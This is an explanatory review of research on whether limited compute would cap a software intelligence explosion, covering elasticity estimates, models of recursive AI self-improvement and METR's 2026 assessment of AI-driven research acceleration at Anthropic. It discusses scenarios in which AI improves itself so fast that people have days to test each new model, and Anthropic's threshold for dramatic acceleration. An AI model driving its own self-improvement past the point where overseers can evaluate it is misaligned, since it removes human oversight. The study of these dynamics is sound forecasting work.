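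The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second version, because it means the number of frontier experiments never changes. Once the regression controls for training compute, research compute has no variation of its own, and the estimate of σ reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. The first estimate is also unstable, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. At 0.89, labour and compute are mild complements rather than substitutes, and the formula with α at 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 300×.

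Readers found other problems when Whitfill and Wu first posted their results online. One calculated that the data implied OpenAI had used about $30 million of research compute over 2023 and 2024, although it was known to have spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that the error would cancel out if it was unrelated to prices, but agreed that it should make people less confident in the results. Another reader doubted that AI companies minimise their costs in the way the method requires. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18, yet the company spends more on chips. Hiring quickly may be expensive, and big buyers of chips may get discounts. Changes in such conditions over the decade would distort the estimate.

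Whitfill and Wu originally said they would choose the second version if they had to, because adding training compute to the first version should not have changed its result if that version were correct. They admitted that this reasoning could fail, since adding a variable to a wrong model can make it worse. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. That seems right, because their earlier study identifies the assumption that matters most but gives little reason to believe either number.

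### Davidson's reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson thinks that compute will limit AI research much less than economists' estimates suggest. He gives seven reasons, two of which concern the reliability of those estimates. They are hard to get right because many other things change along with labour and capital. They also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many thousands. Both points are sound, but they only add uncertainty about where the ceiling is and give no reason to think it is higher.

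Studies of longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms with plenty of workers and too few machines eventually invent ways of working that suit what they have. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise their work like this within days or weeks. In principle, labour could even replace compute entirely, because researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though Davidson says this is hopelessly impractical. It is less clear how fast a laboratory could reorganise, since it would have to find out which new methods work, and that may take experiments too.

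Economists' estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems that do research might be smarter and faster than human researchers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times faster. This is a good reason not to treat AI systems as merely additional workers. It is weaker evidence about the ceiling, because the respondents were imagining talent that already exists, and choosing experiments better cannot help once every experiment is well chosen.

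Davidson next argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiments researchers rely on. A company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability with the same number of chips. A sceptic can answer that the company will also use the better algorithms to train a more capable frontier model. A test close to that model's size will then take the same share of the company's chips as before, so the company can't run any more of these tests.

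In his Forethought note, Davidson replies that researchers may not need tests of that size. He adds that for a decade, frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is the best historical evidence for his view, but the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and may have made up for the lost experiments. Also, if many gains grow with scale, as the MIT experiments suggest, measured efficiency would have kept rising for a while even if researchers had been discovering less.

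Davidson also finds the ceilings implausible. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a company could improve every part of its software, stop bad experiments early and look for entirely new methods. He cannot believe that all this would make progress less than ten times faster, and he doubts that the limit is below thirty times. He therefore concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. But the formula was meant to be used to calculate the limit on speed, so anyone who does not share his intuition about that limit has no reason to accept his range for ρ.

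His last reason is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one has to avoid the need for compute. Researchers might extrapolate from small tests, build better tools around existing models or use AI systems to produce better training data. This argument is strong if these approaches are independent. They may not be, since a company still has to check whether new data or a new method improves its best model, which takes compute.

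Davidson concludes that limited compute is unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Even within his preferred range for ρ, the speed of the early stages could vary a good deal, since a thousand times today's labour makes research 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times faster if it is 0.

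### Applying the formula to the past

A commenter on Davidson's note argued that the formula gives absurd results when applied to earlier years. If one slow researcher were the only person working on AI, the formula with ρ at −0.4 would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times faster than he does alone. Today's companies are obviously more than a few times faster than he would be. Likewise, if a company's only computer were a man with an abacus, the formula would imply that modern chips would hardly help.

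Davidson answered that Bob would be using the formula wrongly, because it gives those ceilings only when more of either input would still help, and Bob would already have far more compute than he could use. This is a fair reply to the thought experiments, but the commenter also argued from history. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the labour by three or four. If the two inputs are in balance today and ρ is −0.4, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012, when labour was a thousandth of today's level and compute a hundred-millionth, would have sped up progress by less than 1%. With ρ at −0.2, the gain would have been about 6%. Hardly anyone who worked on AI in 2012 would believe that twice as many researchers would have helped so little.

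The formula also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share has not shrunk. Davidson accepted the historical argument and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

He pointed out, though, that it has much less force if the second input is near-frontier experiments. Their number has stayed roughly level or fallen a little, while he guesses that labour has grown perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated effort. The formula can accommodate a change of that size. This choice of input also explains the growing budgets, because a company has to buy more compute every year just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

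Against this version, the commenter imagined a copy of OpenAI whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This slower company would probably make progress about ten times more slowly. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to run out at exactly the level human researchers have reached. A defender of the ceiling could reply that the slower company would have more chips than it could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more, which suggests that compute already limits them. Davidson thought this reply possible but expected the slower company to still benefit from more chips, for instance by automatically searching through many designs.

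The historical argument therefore counts strongly against a low ceiling set by total compute, but it doesn't rule out one set by the number of large experiments. The important question is then how large an experiment has to be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They call the evidence on compute "mixed" and say it is unclear whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it.

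Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's size is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand useful tests with the compute for a single frontier run. That raises the limit on the number of experiments once but does not remove it. To keep raising it with a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have to learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests.

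### Settling it by experiment

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. One of their proposals is for an organisation to randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and measure how much each researcher improves a training method. Random assignment would avoid the selection problem that weakens the regressions on past models. They also proposed taking methods that work in small training runs and testing them in larger and larger ones. If most of the methods keep working, researchers can make discoveries without many big experiments.

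Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise both labour and compute across their teams. That would be expensive, so a company could use AI labour in place of extra staff. A company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

Doubling the labour may be too small a change to answer the question. With α at 0.5, the formula implies that this would make research 41% faster if ρ is 0 and 38% faster if it is −0.4. No manager could notice the difference, and even a large experiment might not detect it. A hundred times the labour would make research 10 times faster in the first case and 3.9 times faster in the second. Only AI labour could make such a test affordable, but current systems are not full substitutes for researchers. If a hundredfold increase in AI labour had little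 effect, the cause could be a shortage of compute or the systems' poor judgement about what to try.

Ho and Whitfill also concede that testing whether methods work at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run. Only a few companies could run such a test.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

If research does depend on experimental compute, slower growth in compute would delay AI by holding back both training runs and the discovery of better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long the delay might be. They use METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

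In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through compute used for experiments. Because the time horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

A partial check compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the paper's model requires. But this check covers only the effect of training compute on a finished model, so it cannot show that researchers need compute to discover algorithms.

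The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its future compute, as the press reported them in September 2025. In those projections, growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins. If extra training compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

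Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because labour has no effect on algorithms in it. When they add human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version has no AI researchers either. The forecast estimates what a compute slowdown would do if compute is the bottleneck, so it cannot be evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

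The once-steady trend behind the forecast has also sped up. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. Growth in training compute for frontier models has not sped up to match. Unless experimental compute has grown much faster than outsiders can see, the link between compute and time horizons is weaker than the forecast assumes.

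## Models of self-improving AI with fixed compute

Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, and the supply of chips stops growing. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and that research improves the software again. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the work the next improvement requires. Researchers have used several economic models to try to work out whether it would.

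### When progress accelerates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the two outcomes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the compute it needs, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If doubling the number of copies again takes 6 papers, the two copies need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18, the four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps growing.

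Now suppose the successive doublings require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. They will take two months, a month and a half, and just over a month. If this pattern never changed, progress would become infinite after eight months. In reality the software would approach some physical limit and progress would slow.

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the pace stays the same. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

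Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calculate how long each doubling takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. If p is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden guess that p is about 0.3, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of experimental compute. The table shows how many days each of three successive doublings takes if the first takes 30.

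| r | p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 30 | 40 | 54 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 30 | 26 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 29 | 27 |

r determines whether progress accelerates, and p affects how quickly it does. With r at 1.3, the doublings would become infinitely fast after about 200 days if p is 1, and after about 640 days if p is 0.3.

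Progress can also be very fast for a while without an explosion. In the top row of the table, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the best AI systems' current yearly improvement from hardware and software together. With p at 0.3, the improvement is about 250-fold, because a low p also weakens the slowdown.

### What past research suggests about r

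People can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, researchers at Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs to learn from, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Tadepalli cites a later estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

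Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out the gains from post-training and from entirely new abilities. Either could double r, so they guess r is currently between 1 and 4.

However, researchers had more compute every year during this progress. They could run more experiments, and each new scale of hardware gave them new easy improvements to find. With a fixed supply of chips, they would lose both advantages, so Forethought lowers the estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. This adjustment is a judgement, and nobody has measured r in a field whose compute stayed constant. Most of the historical estimates suggest acceleration, but the range for fixed compute includes a clear slowdown.

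### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time, starting from the estimate for image recognition.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further improvements | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
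| Returns get worse before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

The reduction from 3 to 1.7 is based on some data, the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month halving time for image recognition to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The increase from 1.4 to 2.8 is more speculative. It depends on an estimate of how many extra copies a more capable AI is worth, drawn from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without this increase, the calculation would end at 0.6 and progress would slow down.

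Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6. They simulate what happens after an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In the simulations, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It then speeds up or slows down depending on r, which falls as the software approaches its limits.

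They place those limits 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can automate research. Four of those factors come from their assumption that training this AI takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, while a person learns the same work with about 10²⁴. The rest come from guesses about how far software could improve on the brain, for instance by learning from much more data than a person can take in over a lifetime. Cannell, who thinks the brain is close to the best possible design, would expect far less room for improvement.

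In about 60% of the simulations, AI makes more than three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it makes more than ten. Three years is about the time between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A "year of progress" is what AI has recently gained in a year from compute and software combined. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of this, so three years of AI progress require six years of software progress. The percentages apply only if AI has fully automated the research and nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe.

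Most of this result comes from the initial speed-up. Suppose that progress jumps when the AI researchers start work and then continues at a constant pace. The company will get three years of progress in one year if the jump is at least 6×, and ten years if it is at least 20×. With Davidson and Houlden's range for the jump, the chances of these outcomes are 60% and 17%. These are almost the same as their results, even though this calculation includes no further acceleration. The feedback loop matters more for short bursts. They find about a 40% chance of three years of progress within four months, while a constant pace would give about 21%.

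The evidence for the jump includes a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates of the total implied that software progress would become 10× faster, while their separate estimates for each source of improvement implied 28×. A simple formula gave 15×. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8×, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

The formula assumes that ρ is 0, so extra research labour can speed up research without limit. If ρ is −0.4 and labour and compute have equal weight, even a thousand times as much labour makes research only 4.9× faster, which is less than the 6× needed for three years of progress in one. The dispute about experimental compute therefore affects this forecast at least as much as the value of r does.

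### How long each generation takes

A company can use a more efficient program as soon as someone writes it, but a more capable model usually requires a new training run, which can take months. If every generation takes three months and is twice as good as the last, progress is exponential but its growth rate stays constant. More researchers can make each generation a bigger improvement, but for progress to become extremely fast, the time per generation also has to shrink.

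Better algorithms can shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could finish a run in a third of the time and still give the new model ten times as much effective compute. The company would get the new model sooner but give up some of the possible gain in ability.

Davidson and Houlden test the effect of training time by requiring it to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. On their best guess, software would have to double about five times to double the pace once without this requirement. With it, software needs one more doubling to make up for the shorter training run. This hardly changes the chance of making three years of progress in one year.

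If the pace of AI progress doubled five times, a three-month training run would shrink to less than three days. People would have very little time to test one model before the next was ready.

### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

AI does only part of the research today. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is nevertheless strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more compute or staff. Their condition is that the product of three responses is greater than 1:

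(efficiency to research effort) × (research effort to AI capability) × (AI capability to efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The first, which corresponds to r, is measured over the long run, so it already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, so it does more research, which improves efficiency further. If the product of the elasticities is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one.

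The researchers assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3× a year. This makes the first response equal to 1, so doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale using the *Rosetta Stone* method. Doubling a model's effective compute raises its score by about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

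For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, so they conclude that the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

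Both percentages could easily be wrong. The 9% refers to staff productivity, but research also needs compute. If staff account for a third of research spending, quadrupling their productivity raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The feedback would then have to be about five times stronger.

The 15% requirement assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. If it grows 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess, the return to research is about 2.1 and each point has to add only 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so it doesn't show any recent change, and the researchers expect each point to be worth more now than at the start. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

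An acceleration could also end quickly if AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose two parts of a training run each use half the compute, and AI can improve just one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any compute, the run would still need half as much as before.

METR found signs of such limits when it gave AI agents the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. The returns from paying people fell much more slowly. This is one narrow task, but this kind of optimisation should suit AI well because a computer can check every result.

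### What happens if better methods need more compute

The feedback condition assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same as more training compute. The MIT experiments suggest that this may be wrong, because much of the transformer's advantage appears only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this would do to self-improvement:

capability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

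A is the quality of a company's algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 does not increase capability further until the company gets more compute. A company with brilliant AI researchers could therefore discover much better algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

The researchers also give a reason why past progress may be a poor guide to progress with fixed compute. Developers expected their training runs to keep growing, which gave them an incentive to look for methods that work well at large scale. They could not easily have tested methods for much larger runs, and they had less reason to search for ones that suit a fixed amount of compute. AI researchers without new chips might look for different improvements. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun did find many improvements at a fixed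 scale, but the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 a year. This is some evidence that progress would continue, though more slowly.

### Counting AI workers and the tasks they can do

Most of these models treat a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform one of the world's best AI researchers. He therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of inference compute can do on tasks AI already performs, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

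Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for an explosion to happen. If only efficiency improves, millions of AI workers will wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both must be above 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5× a year and research staff about 2.4×, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research slightly more than doubles efficiency, which is barely enough to sustain the next doubling.

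To estimate the capability return, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. He then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still requires people. The resulting estimate is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

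The evidence for the high estimate of the capability return is thin. Tadepalli estimates how common long tasks are from the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. METR designed these tasks as tests, so they may not resemble the mix of work in an AI company. If he included every task over one hour, the return would fall to about 1.4. A project that takes a researcher six months could also be difficult for reasons that are absent from a day-long task.

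Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers. An explosion happened in 49% of them, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency return is so close to 1 that small changes to his assumptions can move it above or below 1. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other numbers would remove 24%.

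Tadepalli estimates that rate as a weighted average of four measurements, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models and splitting the rest equally among language-model training, image recognition and the MIT experiments. He counts only the MIT gains that do not depend on scale, which amount to 2.6× over eleven years. If efficiency grew that slowly, the return would be about 0.1 and an explosion would be impossible in his model. Leaving the MIT figure out of the average would raise the return to about 1.26. However, the MIT team measured training efficiency, while Tadepalli's model uses the efficiency of running an AI, which may improve at a different rate.

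This model includes only inference compute. It sets no limit on training or experimental compute, although a limit on either could prevent an explosion even when both returns are above 1. It also leaves out some ways an explosion could happen. In the model, people always have some research tasks left to do, so it can't show what would happen after full automation. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person is modeled only as a more efficient worker.

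### Why the answers differ

The models begin at different stages of automation. Davidson and Houlden start after AI has taken over all research, while Tadepalli asks whether AI is taking over tasks quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback when people still do much of the work. Feedback that is too weak now could become strong enough later, so their result is compatible with a forecast of rapid progress after full automation.

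The models also measure research effort differently. Tadepalli counts only staff, which gives growth of about 2.4× a year. If research effort also includes experimental compute, weighted by its share of spending, it has grown about 3.2× a year. The same improvement in software then implies a lower return to research, because it took more effort. The table shows the return for three of the efficiency rates from earlier studies.

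| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return, counting only staff | Return, counting staff and experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (NanoGPT speedrun) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3× (pre-training of language models) | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.6 | 2.0 |

At 3× a year, the choice of what to count determines whether the return is above or below 1, but at 1.6× or 10× it doesn't. The 10× guess comes from a period when training compute was growing quickly, and the speedrun figure covers only one small model. Neither directly measures what a large company could do with the chips it already has.

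Davidson and Houlden also disagree with Tadepalli about how much a more capable AI is worth. Davidson and Houlden double r to account for capability, while Tadepalli relies on the falling cost of fixed results and treats the ability to do new tasks separately. Their final numbers, 1.2 and 1.07, are therefore similar without confirming each other. Davidson and Houlden reach theirs by raising a historical estimate a long way and then lowering it to slightly below where it started.

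None of these models includes a fixed limit on progress from experimental compute. If large experiments are essential, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, all of the models overstate the chance of a long acceleration. In the condition used by Cunningham and colleagues, such a limit would appear as a response that weakens over time, so a product above 1 today could later fall below 1.

With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights on labour and compute, the 5.7× ceiling would still allow a considerable speed-up. If software supplies half of AI progress and new ideas do not become harder to find, a company could fit almost three years of recent progress into one year without buying more chips. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the limit would be about 1.4 years of progress in one year.

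## Measurements from inside AI companies

To predict how far AI could improve itself on fixed hardware, we need to know how much research speeds up when a company adds AI labour but little extra compute. AI companies are partway through this experiment. If AI labour grows much faster than compute and progress doesn't speed up, compute or something else must be the limit. If progress does speed up, a shortage of labour was holding algorithms back. Outsiders rarely have any of the three figures needed to check this, all from the same months: how much research AI does, how much compute the company uses for research, and how fast its best models improve.

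### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which invited METR to examine its internal data. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about 15 key employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, and staff surveys. METR takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

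METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

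After considering the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×. METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year.

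METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but calls this number very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

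Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. Much of the evidence was ambiguous even to people who saw it, and METR's own team disagreed about it.

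### What the index can miss

The result depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 (the safety and capability report published with the model) gave a speed-up of about 1.7×. METR got a higher figure because it included these newer models. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

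The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on research as a whole. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year afterward look like an acceleration. But METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, reports that models are also getting harder to test.

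A model's score also reflects the work of building it, much of it done months earlier. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic had already seen the index bend upwards with that model and credited human research. METR's later estimate could be consistent with this, since AI may have contributed little to the models of late 2025 and much more to those of the following autumn.

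### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR's central numbers do not imply such a doubling either, although its conclusion six weeks later sounds like the opposite of Anthropic's. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz says the Opus 5.5 card gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5×, which is consistent with that figure.

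With 80% of the increase coming from AI, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI's contribution alone to double it. That is well within METR's confidence interval, so METR's data cannot rule out a doubling. The two estimates therefore overlap, and they use somewhat different models.

There is more disagreement about how Anthropic should classify the result under its own safety policy. Based on the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish has promised a report from Anthropic on its position.

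### Anthropic's figures on code and research

Anthropic's own figures suggest much larger changes, but they measure parts of the research process, and a company can do one part much faster without finishing the whole any sooner. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code merged in May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

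Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used economic models to estimate what the eightfold increase in lines of code implies about productivity. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, all the models he tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He says some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption about quality and concision is the weakest point, since an AI can add extra lines with little effort.

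In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Here, "leads" means that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to estimate these shares, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the result. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the figures and estimated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

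Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would not measure how much faster research goes. If that quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters.

Staff give the highest estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains differ from company-wide gains. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier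 Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

It is also unclear what people mean by such a number. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered one strict definition. The gain is fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep the AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. By this definition, an engineer who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time may gain far less than fourfold, because they spend much of the day on other things.

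### Compute grew too

METR ruled out a faster rise in training compute, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published three weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did this. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so extra experimental compute becomes more valuable and the company has a strong reason to provide it.

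Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI doubles the work that researchers get done and compute stays fixed, research becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its experimental compute, research becomes twice as fast, and AI labour accounts for only 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% reduces AI's share of the whole acceleration to 44% and attributes 36% to compute.

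The table, calculated with the same formula, shows what could cause the pace of research to double. "Extra" compute means compute beyond what the company would have had if its earlier growth had continued.

| Extra experimental compute | Productivity gain needed | Share due to AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5× | 100% |
| 1.5× | 2.5× | 74% |
| 2× | 2× | 55% |
| 3× | 1.4× | 29% |

An outsider who sees research double in speed but doesn't know how much experimental compute grew can't tell whether AI made researchers 1.4 times or 3.5 times as productive.

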